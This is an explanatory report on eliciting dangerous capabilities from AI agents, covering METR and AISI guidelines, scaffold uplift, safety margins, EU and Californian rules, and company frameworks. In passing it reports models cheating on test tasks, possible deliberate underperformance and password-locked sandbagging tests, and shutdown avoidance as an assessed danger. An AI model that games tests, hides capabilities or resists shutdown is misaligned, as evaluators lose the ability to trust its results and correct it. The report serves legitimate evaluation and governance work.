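In a thorough search, the evaluator starts with several scaffolds, improves them on development tasks, and runs the best one on separate test tasks. The evaluator also reads the failed runs, raises the budget until capability levels off, and reports the best result with its uncertainty.

METR (2024) describes much of this procedure in its elicitation guidelines. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, use a command line, and handle tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, evaluators use whichever scores highest. They find and fix the most common causes of failure on the development tasks. They can stop after dealing with every major cause, or after the top five if new ones keep appearing.

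METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, a bug cut off the instructions, or the model submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget left.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- **Tradeoffs** have an easy fix for one task that could cause problems on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less would produce mistakes elsewhere.

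Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 test tasks, and 15 of its 60 failures are spurious. The evaluator can fix the causes and rerun those 15 tasks, which gives a score between 40% and 55%. Alternatively, the evaluator can count them as successes, which gives 55% and estimates what more elicitation would achieve without anyone having to do it. Real failures still count as failures. For tradeoffs, the evaluator can either correct them during the test or try to fix them on the development tasks and accept any that remain.

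The guidelines make it harder to discount a success than a failure. To discount a success, an evaluator needs specific evidence, such as a bug in the task or a memorised solution. Otherwise, someone who wanted a model to look harmless could dismiss its successes as flukes. A development score far above the test score suggests that the evaluator has fitted the setup to the development tasks.

These checks depend on reading transcripts, the full records of what a model did. The AISI post *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. Transcripts can also reveal scores that are too high. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool that searches its old transcripts for cheating.

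UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, puts more weight on experimental method. Under the protocol, researchers choose a suitable baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the data they tune on. They record which techniques worked and which failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. They also fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help.

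Neither procedure can rule out a much better setup. METR says in a footnote that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. It asks evaluators only to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. METR had not yet used the guidelines in a full evaluation when it published them, and it called them informed guesses. UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

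A model might also hide what it can do. METR suggests, but doesn't require, testing the whole procedure on a model trained to perform badly unless it receives a password. If the procedure doesn't recover the hidden ability, it could also miss one in a real evaluation.

Later guidance hasn't replaced these documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) refers readers to other sources on scaffold design, including METR's example protocol, which METR describes as "intended only as a conservative early warning".

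### What a small budget can add

An evaluator can also work within an adversary's budget and see how much they can improve an agent. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton did this with an agent for hacking exercises in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They allowed 8 hours of computation, costing less than $36, on one H100, a chip common in AI data centres. They ruled out help from stronger models or outside experts.

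The original agent solved 58% of the test exercises on an average attempt. Within the budget, the researchers raised this score by more than 40% in relative terms, to at least 81%.

The size of the gain may differ for other models or tasks. The test had only 36 exercises, from a competition for high-school students, and the agent used an open model from 2024. The higher score was also measured with repeated attempts allowed, which a real target might not permit. But almost anyone could afford the $36, and a real attacker could use the outside help that the study excluded. This is good evidence that testing an agent only as its designers left it can miss a large, cheap improvement.

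Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and the length of runs until performance levels off, and demonstrate the plateau. If performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, as it was in AISI's hacking exercises, the evaluator has to report a rising curve instead of a maximum.

A risk assessment may need a separate maximum for each kind of attacker. AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computation. The highest score an amateur can reach with $36 may be far below what a well-funded team can achieve with the same model.

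### Forecasts under low and high elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) estimated how much difference elicitation would make to future models. It started from a large gap in existing results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the paper's own simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the model.

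Their scaffold had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The best public scaffolds typically used more computation or more tools, and often had prompts written for the benchmark. The 29-point gap therefore reflects differences in both H and b.

The forecasts have two steps. The first fits a straight line to the ratings of leading models over time on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The second fits an S-shaped curve that converts these ratings into benchmark scores. For SWE-bench Verified and the hacking benchmark Cybench, the low-elicitation forecast uses only results from the simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast also uses results from public leaderboards. The table shows the forecasts for January 2026.

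| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 matches a human expert) | 0.73 | No forecast |

In these forecasts, good elicitation makes a difference of nearly two years on SWE-bench Verified. The high forecast reaches 90% in March 2026 and the low one in January 2028. The gap is smaller on Cybench, which Pimpale and colleagues think is because few people had tried hard to raise scores on it.

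Results from GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, suggest that the low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been much too low. The model scored 75.2% in Lin and colleagues' starting scaffold but 55.0% in Zhang and colleagues' minimal one, which almost exactly matches the forecast. Both scaffolds are simple and could count as "low elicitation", so the term is too vague to settle whether the forecast was right. Zhang and colleagues' step limit or smaller sample of problems might explain the difference in scores.

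The high forecast may have been too optimistic. GPT-5.4 reached 75.6% in Lin and colleagues' improved scaffold, about 11 points below the forecast. This result is weak evidence about the best possible score, because their search used a different benchmark and a scaffold built for bug fixing might do better. The forecast was also quite uncertain, as its 95% interval for the date of reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027.

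The improved scaffold added almost nothing, although the forecasts for low and high elicitation differed by 33 points. One likely reason is that Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models without reasoning training. They warned that such training might make their forecasts too low. Reasoning training and the benchmark's contamination would both leave less for a scaffold to add.

### What METR disclosed about one model

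In November 2025, METR published a detailed report on its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. The main result was a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. The report also shows how other choices would have changed that result.

| Choice | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, with cheating counted as failure | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min | Not given |
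| Cheating counted as success | About 3 h 50 min | Upper end about 10 h |
| Both changes | About 5 h 15 min | 2 h to 17 h 24 min |

METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried Codex and a simple scaffold with compaction, but both seemed to do worse than its usual scaffold. Codex had an estimated time horizon of under an hour. METR couldn't run the three scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

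An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and reviewers confirmed 14. METR removed the faulty tasks after looking only at failed runs, which biases that estimate upwards. The table therefore shows how much the result depends on such decisions better than it shows which number is most accurate.

METR also relied on information that only the developer had. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed relevant capabilities in the model and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements. It found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning, but considered this weak evidence. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

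METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance over the next six months. It combined the uncertainty in the current result and in past growth, and took the 97.5th percentile. It also assumed that OpenAI might have been using an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the tested level. METR adopted 20 hours as a more cautious upper bound.

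METR judged that even 20 hours would be too little for either of the dangers it was assessing: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can support itself and avoid being shut down. This conclusion depends on METR's view that agents do worse in real settings than on its benchmark, and it assumes no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computation.

The estimate allows for new models as well as better use of the existing one, so it should more than cover scaffold improvements that follow the past trend. But METR's test suite could barely have detected a model at that level. When METR took the best result any agent had achieved on each task, the combined horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks.

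### Calculating a safety margin

A *safety margin* is the distance between a model's tested capability and a danger threshold. Let T be the tested level, D the threshold, and U the uplift expected while the result remains valid. The model should stay below the threshold if

T + U < D

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of dangerous tasks, the threshold is 80%, and the result is valid for one year. The safety margin is 20 points.

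| | Uplift of 5 points a year | Uplift of 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected level after one year | 65% | 90% |
| Position relative to the threshold | 15 points below | 10 points above |
| Tested score must be below | 75% | 50% |
| Time until a 20-point margin runs out | 4 years | 8 months |

The last row assumes that uplift grows steadily, but in practice a single new scaffold could use up the whole margin in a day.

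Allowances of 5 points and 30 points are both plausible. Lee and colleagues' search added 2 to 4 points to strong scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, and METR's work on GPT-4 added 8. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured from a simple scaffold, was 29. The right allowance therefore depends heavily on how hard the evaluator has already tried to raise the score. Someone who tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% and allowed 30 points would have expected at most 63%, and someone who tested it at 62% and allowed 5 would have expected at most 67%. Adding the small allowance to the weaker test result would be a serious mistake, because it gives a maximum of 38%, far below the 62% the model scored in the stronger test.

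The average expected uplift can also be misleading. If there is a 70% chance of a 5-point uplift and a 30% chance of a 30-point uplift, the average is 12.5 points. The model in the example would then have an expected level of 72.5%, which is below the threshold, but a 30% chance of crossing it. When the harm could be severe, it makes more sense to plan for an unusually large uplift, as METR did by taking the 97.5th percentile. The tested score is uncertain too. If the true value could be as high as 66%, a 5-point uplift could leave the model only 9 points below the threshold instead of 15.

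Davidson and colleagues' proposed safety buffer would build such a margin into release decisions. A developer would restrict deployment, or take other protective measures, before a model reached the level considered dangerous. It could do this by lowering either the success rate needed to pass a task or the number of tasks the model has to pass.

Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, for example, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. A model that solved half the tasks one time in ten and never solved the others would therefore reach the threshold with an average score of only 5%. This provides a wide margin against repeated attempts, since 22 independent attempts at a 10% success rate have a 90% chance of producing at least one success. It offers less protection if a new tool lets the model do tasks it always failed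 before.

Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model and can block risky enhancements. These measures don't help once someone has stolen the model or the developer has released its weights.

### Can anyone estimate the effect of unknown scaffolds?

All of this requires a value for U, but nobody knows what scaffolds people will invent. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 60 points higher in Han and colleagues' scaffold than with OpenAI's own memory settings, so even an allowance of 30 points would have been far too small. The benchmark's squared scoring exaggerates the gap. Han and colleagues also designed their scaffold for these games, but an attacker could likewise design one for a particular target.

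Past results still provide some guidance, because the largest gains have often come from giving the model something it clearly lacked. If the transcripts show that a model keeps forgetting what it has learned, as happened on ARC-AGI-3, an evaluator can give it a better memory before calculating the margin. Later scaffolds then have less to improve, because the baseline is already well tuned.

This guidance is weakest for new kinds of tasks. The gap on Cybench was small because of a lack of effort, so it would not have justified a small allowance. Davidson and colleagues suggested studying whether the total gain from enhancements has a ceiling. A ceiling would limit U even if nobody could predict the individual techniques. Without a known ceiling, an evaluator can estimate a likely range but can't guarantee a maximum.

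METR's guidelines suggest two ways to check such estimates afterwards. Another team can try to beat the evaluator's score, and the evaluator can compare later performance with the original projection. If an evaluator made that comparison for 20 models and found that uplift exceeded the allowance for three, it would have reason to increase its allowances or retest sooner.

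## What current rules require developers to test

A developer that leaves a safety margin, or retests a model when a better scaffold appears, does so partly by choice and partly because of laws and its own published policies. Most of these rules require a company to assess or disclose risks, and few result in anything like a certificate. They differ on who carries out the assessment, what is assessed (a model, a product or a company), which tools and scaffolds a test must include, and what triggers a new assessment. This section describes the rules as of early October 2026.

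### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many applications. A company that builds such an application is a *downstream provider*. If a start-up builds a research agent on Claude, Anthropic is the model's provider and the start-up is the system's. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the wording as of 30 July 2026.

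The strictest duties for models apply to those with *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Article 51 puts a model in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change this test.

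The presumption depends only on training compute. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 calculations falls below the threshold. If an enhancement equivalent to five times as much training compute made it perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 calculations, the presumption still wouldn't apply.

The Commission can close this gap by designating a model individually. The criteria in Annex XIII include benchmark results, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to". Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, lists the same factors. The Commission says in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

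This is the Act's clearest recognition that a model's surroundings affect its risk. The Commission weighs tools when it decides whether a model belongs in the class, but nothing in the annex requires the provider to test the model with them. The wording clearly covers a search tool that the provider supplies, but it doesn't specify whether tools that customers connect also count, and customers can connect almost any tool to a modern model.

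Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate it using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and testing tools, and to try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. Because this covers use, the provider has a reason to consider what others will build with the model, but Article 55 doesn't specify a scaffold, a token budget or a date for retesting. The provider carries out the evaluation itself.

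Providers must also keep technical documentation up to date, including their evaluation strategies and results, and show it to the authorities on request. Downstream providers are entitled to information that gives them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and to a description of how it interacts with outside software. The required information doesn't include evaluation results, so the start-up may never learn which scaffold Anthropic used in its tests.

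Building a scaffold uses no training compute, so it doesn't normally turn the start-up into the provider of a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating someone who modifies a model as its provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

### Products that need their own assessment

The part of the Act closest to certification applies to *high-risk AI systems*, such as programs that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The CE marking then indicates that it does. Independent bodies carry out some of these assessments, but providers of recruitment systems do their own.

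This assessment covers the product and its intended purpose, so a new scaffold can trigger another one. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and later adds web search so that the model can look them up. Even if the weights are the same, the company needs a new assessment if it didn't foresee this change in the first one and the change either affects compliance or alters the program's intended purpose.

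However, the high-risk rules cover listed uses and regulated products, and a general coding agent that is good at hacking may fall under neither category. The rules also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). One authority can therefore examine both Codex and the OpenAI model inside it, but the change doesn't oblige OpenAI to test them together.

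### The EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail missing from Article 55. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and Meta declined to sign it. A provider that doesn't follow the Code must still show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Its provisions on elicitation are the most specific in these public rules. According to the summary in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and match both what potential attackers could do and how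 people are likely to use the model. Example measures include adjusting test-time compute, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

Matching the expected use means giving the model equivalent scaffolding or tools. A developer that plans to sell its model inside a coding agent can't test it only as a chatbot. The Code also covers integrations already in use for similar models, if the developer knows of them. It doesn't name a particular scaffold or set a minimum number of tokens, so what it requires depends mostly on how "state-of-the-art" is interpreted.

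The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published practices with this provision. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests and results for five attempts per task in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both raise the budget b. Published reports can leave out work that a developer did privately, so the comparison shows what developers disclosed more reliably than how much testing they did.

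The Code also requires a safety margin, the size of which signatories choose themselves. The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment and under-elicitation during it, two reasons a model may be more capable in use than in testing.

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, says that it covers how the company identified, analysed and mitigated systemic risks. The company has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The Code gives several examples:

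- The model's capabilities have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation during use.
- People use the model differently, or have built it into different kinds of system.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments have cast doubt on whether the earlier test results carry over to real conditions, or have greatly improved evaluation methods.

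If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If outsiders publish a much better hacking scaffold, the developer has a reasonable time to respond after it learns of the grounds for an update. The duty therefore depends on what the developer notices and considers material.

Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and surroundings are unchanged, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe to a model that has already passed a full assessment. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, such as dates or amounts of computation. METR (2025) built an example company framework around the Code, with trigger points for both light and full evaluations during development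 and after release.

Signatories must test their models themselves and also bring in independent external evaluators. They can skip the external evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Even with external evaluation, the developer only submits a report to a regulator. It receives no certificate, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released.

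### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including later fine-tuning. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the framework as "enterprise-wide", which means that much of the law concerns how the company operates. The law also requires a public report on each new frontier model. For a large developer, the report covers the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of the developer's risk assessments, and any role outside evaluators played.

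*California SB 53* (2025) aims for "more transparency" and doesn't require any particular test or scaffold. A company that tested its model in a bare scaffold could comply by reporting the assessment accurately, as long as it hadn't committed to more in its own framework. The company doesn't have to hire an outside evaluator, but it must disclose to what extent it used one.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains that the report is due before a developer makes a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, available to third parties. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so the company largely sets that threshold itself. On an ordinary reading, a new scaffold around unchanged weights is probably not a modified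 *model*, even if it greatly improves performance.

Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year. Normally every three months, they must submit summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Neither schedule requires them to retest a released model in the latest scaffolds.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with scaffolds more directly. It would have required large developers to describe how they test whether a model could become more dangerous if someone ran it with more computation or combined it with other software. Amendments in 2026 replaced that text with requirements close to those of SB 53. The amended act requires a published framework and disclosures about new models, but the state doesn't certify the models.

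### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither certifies a model or an application, though the two laws can look like a certification scheme for AI.

Under SB 813, the state will designate auditors as *independent verification organizations* if they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to develop the criteria. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, but its summary still describes a new commission that the final law doesn't create.

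The state verifies the auditor, who may assess a model or a whole system. The law's "covered AI audit" examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A company could pass such an audit by following its testing procedures well, without showing that its model stays below some level of capability.

Auditors propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply, and the law doesn't say which scaffolds they should use. When choosing auditors, the agency must consider whether they can assess a system or model "in operation". That criterion could encourage tests of deployed systems, but it doesn't require audits to include them. Auditors also report every year on their methods, funding and independence, but these reports don't involve retesting.

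Developers don't have to hire these auditors. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. The law states that it is not a state endorsement of any system or model. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit, but the audit isn't conclusive.

An early draft of the bill would have gone much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's changes, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify both AI models and AI applications, and to withdraw certification from any that fell short. Certification would have given developers legal protection. If a certified model or application injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had exercised reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The legislature dropped the certification and the presumption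 but kept the idea of approved outside assessors.

AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards auditing requirements.

### Company frameworks

Because SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, their frameworks matter a good deal. Companies revise these frameworks often, so a provision in one version may be missing from the next.

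**OpenAI's** April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, including some that the company uses only internally. It aims to measure the full capability an attacker could get out of a model, so testers use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, testing may also include fine-tuning.

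A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding a major feature, can trigger a new assessment if it makes the earlier report no longer applicable. This trigger is broader than SB 53's because it can apply even when the weights stay the same. The listed examples don't include a new scaffold built by an outside team. An internal group reviews the results, and OpenAI uses outside evaluators when it thinks a deployment needs deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available.

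Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set the most specific retesting rule. It required the company to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also required evaluations every three months, even if nobody had trained a larger model, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

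In October 2024, Anthropic relaxed the testing interval to six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, and kept the fourfold increase as a separate trigger. Testers had to consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also had to informally forecast how much capability further elicitation might add before the next round of tests. This forecast is an estimate of the uplift U.

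Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this structure with Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models, the ways they could cause harm, and its safeguards together. This restores a regular schedule, but for reporting on overall risk rather than repeating the same tests on each model.

**Google DeepMind** made a similar change. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, Google instead assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions of the model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

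Google DeepMind also tries to give models suitable scaffolding in its tests, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build. This is close to the Code's requirement to match expected use. OpenAI's written standard is stricter, because the best available scaffold may be better than the one most customers will use. None of the three frameworks includes a fixed list of scaffolds or a minimum budget that an outsider could check.

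### The rules compared

| Rule | What is assessed | Tools and scaffolds in the test | Trigger for a new assessment | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Model, including risks from its use | State-of-the-art methods; no scaffold specified | No fixed interval | Provider |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Product and its intended purpose | The product as sold | Substantial modification | Provider or independent body |
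| EU Code of Practice | Model, in its expected uses | Must match attackers and expected use | Material change; usually every six months for the most capable models | Provider and external evaluators, with exemptions |
| California SB 53 | Model and company framework | Developer's choice | New or substantially modified model | Developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditor; audits are voluntary | Auditor's choice | None for models | State assesses auditors |
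| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Model and company framework | Developer's choice | Similar to SB 53 | Developer |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Models and major agentic systems | Best available scaffolds | New model or significant change in deployment | OpenAI, sometimes with outsiders |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | Overall risk from its models | 2024 version: what a realistic attacker could use | Risk Report every three to six months | Anthropic |
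| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Model | Scaffolding suited to likely systems | First release, then material improvement | Google |

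## Whether a model's certificate can cover the systems built on it

Under most of these rules, a developer tests its model in setups it chooses, and customers then run the model in their own. A certificate based on the tests covers the customers' systems only if the results also hold in their setups.

### What a certificate has to establish

Let D be the level of capability that counts as dangerous. The tests show that

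B(M, H, b) < D for every scaffold H and budget b that the evaluator tried.

Safety in use requires that

B(M, H, b) < D for every H and b that users can reach while the certificate is valid.

Users can also add other models, so a complete version would have to cover B({M, M₂}, H, b) for every additional model M₂ they could obtain.

A model that passes its tests may still be unsafe in use, because users can run it in setups that the evaluator never tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of software flaw) in a security benchmark. In a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% with one attempt and 100% with several.

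A certificate can still be useful without a proof. If evaluators search harder than any attacker will, their failure to find a dangerous capability is good evidence that attackers won't find one. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for human misuse, but they think current evaluations fall well short of that standard. They think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state. They are more pessimistic about a misaligned AI acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator had discovered.

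A more realistic certificate would therefore state what a particular kind of attacker can't do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For example, an evaluator could test whether a small team with $10,000 and six months is likely to get M past D.

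AISI's hacking results show how much a model's certification can depend on the number of tokens it is allowed per task. Suppose a regulator refuses to certify any model with an 80% time horizon above 8 hours on these tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models have a horizon of about 2 hours, a quarter of the limit, and appear to pass. With 50 million tokens, their horizon is about 14 hours and they fail.

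If the horizon grows as a power of the budget between these two points, it reaches 8 hours at about 21 million tokens. Almost any attacker could afford that, since runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average in AISI's earlier experiments. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain, so the true crossing point could be much higher or lower. The budget doesn't always change the decision. The horizon of the other model AISI describes rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, so that model passes at both budgets.

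### The case for certifying models

Few companies can train a leading model, but almost anyone can build a scaffold. A regulator could plausibly supervise those few companies but would struggle even to list the systems built on their models.

Most systems built on frontier models probably don't need their own test for dangerous capabilities. Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, want regulation to extend beyond models, but they acknowledge that most of these systems, such as language-learning apps and customer service agents, don't advance what AI can do. These systems use tools and prompts that are now standard, so a good test of the model would already include something similar.

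Developers can also test a model with much better scaffolds than the average customer uses. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available. Barnett and Thiergart point out that developers can test a version without safety training, or fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks. If outsiders can do neither, the developer's test may draw out more capability than most of them could.

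Replacing the model often matters more than improving the scaffold, as it did on Terminal-Bench 2. Goemans and colleagues consider a similar objection to their position, that the most impressive scaffolds have needed a model at or near the frontier. One example is Big Sleep, a Google system that found a previously unknown flaw in real software.

They reply that cheaper enhancements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best systems still depend on the best models. This is a good reason to care about scaffolds and also to test models, because thoroughly testing a new model is still the best way to find out early which dangers are within anyone's reach.

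### The case against relying on the certificate

Davidson and colleagues made one of the earliest arguments against focusing only on training. A government that monitors large collections of AI chips might detect someone training a frontier model, but it wouldn't detect the same person enhancing an existing one, because enhancement takes far less compute. They describe an agent that combined several instances of GPT-4 with laboratory equipment. Given a request such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", it looked up a procedure, then wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and instructions for human staff. An enhancement like this might barely change a model's general benchmark scores while greatly increasing the capability that a certificate is supposed to limit.

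Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes a related argument about test-time compute. He suggests a rule of thumb for comparing it with training compute, where each quantity is a power of ten:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in test-time compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ calculations and run with 10,000 times the usual test-time compute would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ calculations. Yet its training compute is well below the thresholds in European and Californian law. Ord wrote that this "threatens to break this entire approach".

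By October 2025 he had softened this conclusion. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), he says that test-time compute complicates training-compute thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean regulators should abandon them. Gains often level off after test-time compute has grown by a few powers of ten, and the most capable models are still likely to be those trained with the most compute. He suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of specific capabilities with large budgets.

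Ord mainly criticizes the rules that decide which models to regulate. His criticism gives regulators a reason to test some smaller models and to use larger budgets, but it isn't an objection to certifying a model based on good tests.

Goemans and colleagues argue that testing before release may become "structurally inefficient" as more improvement comes from outside the model. They expect stronger models to benefit more from complex scaffolds, so developers would have to anticipate a growing number of possible systems. Once someone has worked out how to build a good scaffold, others can copy it freely. The paper cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in 2025 and used it for hacking.

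Goemans and colleagues also identify a source of uplift that even an excellent scaffold search would miss. A government might connect a model to undisclosed software vulnerabilities or classified weapons research, which the developer doesn't have and so can't include in a test. Only a few organisations hold such material, and they say it is very hard to estimate how much it would add to a model's capability.

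One unusually effective scaffold is enough to make a model's certificate wrong. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, arguing that capability now "resides in the scaffolding as much as the model". That is too strong as a general claim, since METR found no clear benefit from Claude Code or Codex over simpler scaffolds.

Combinations of models create a different problem, because there may be nobody responsible for testing them. Johan Land's ARC-AGI-2 system used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each company could have tested its own model properly without anyone testing the three together, and no amount of testing by one developer can close that gap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation deploys every agent from those in which several organisations' agents interact. A single organisation can set rules for the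 whole system and test it, but in a shared system each organisation governs only its own agents. Mixing models may matter less for capability than new scaffolds or larger budgets do, because the evidence that it produces large gains is weak.

### When a best-case test overstates the risk

A test of the most a model can do may be a poor guide to what a more limited product can do. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer questions about deliveries. The product can read the shop's orders but can't run code or browse the web, and it stops after 20,000 tokens. If the model fails a safety test because it can hack when given a command line and 50 million tokens, that doesn't show the delivery assistant is dangerous. Banning every product built on the model because of that result would prevent many harmless uses.

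Some companies give AI systems less autonomy than the systems could technically handle. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. The company limits its autonomy because unsupervised repairs can corrupt other data. Another system in the paper is allowed only to give advice, although it is capable of more.

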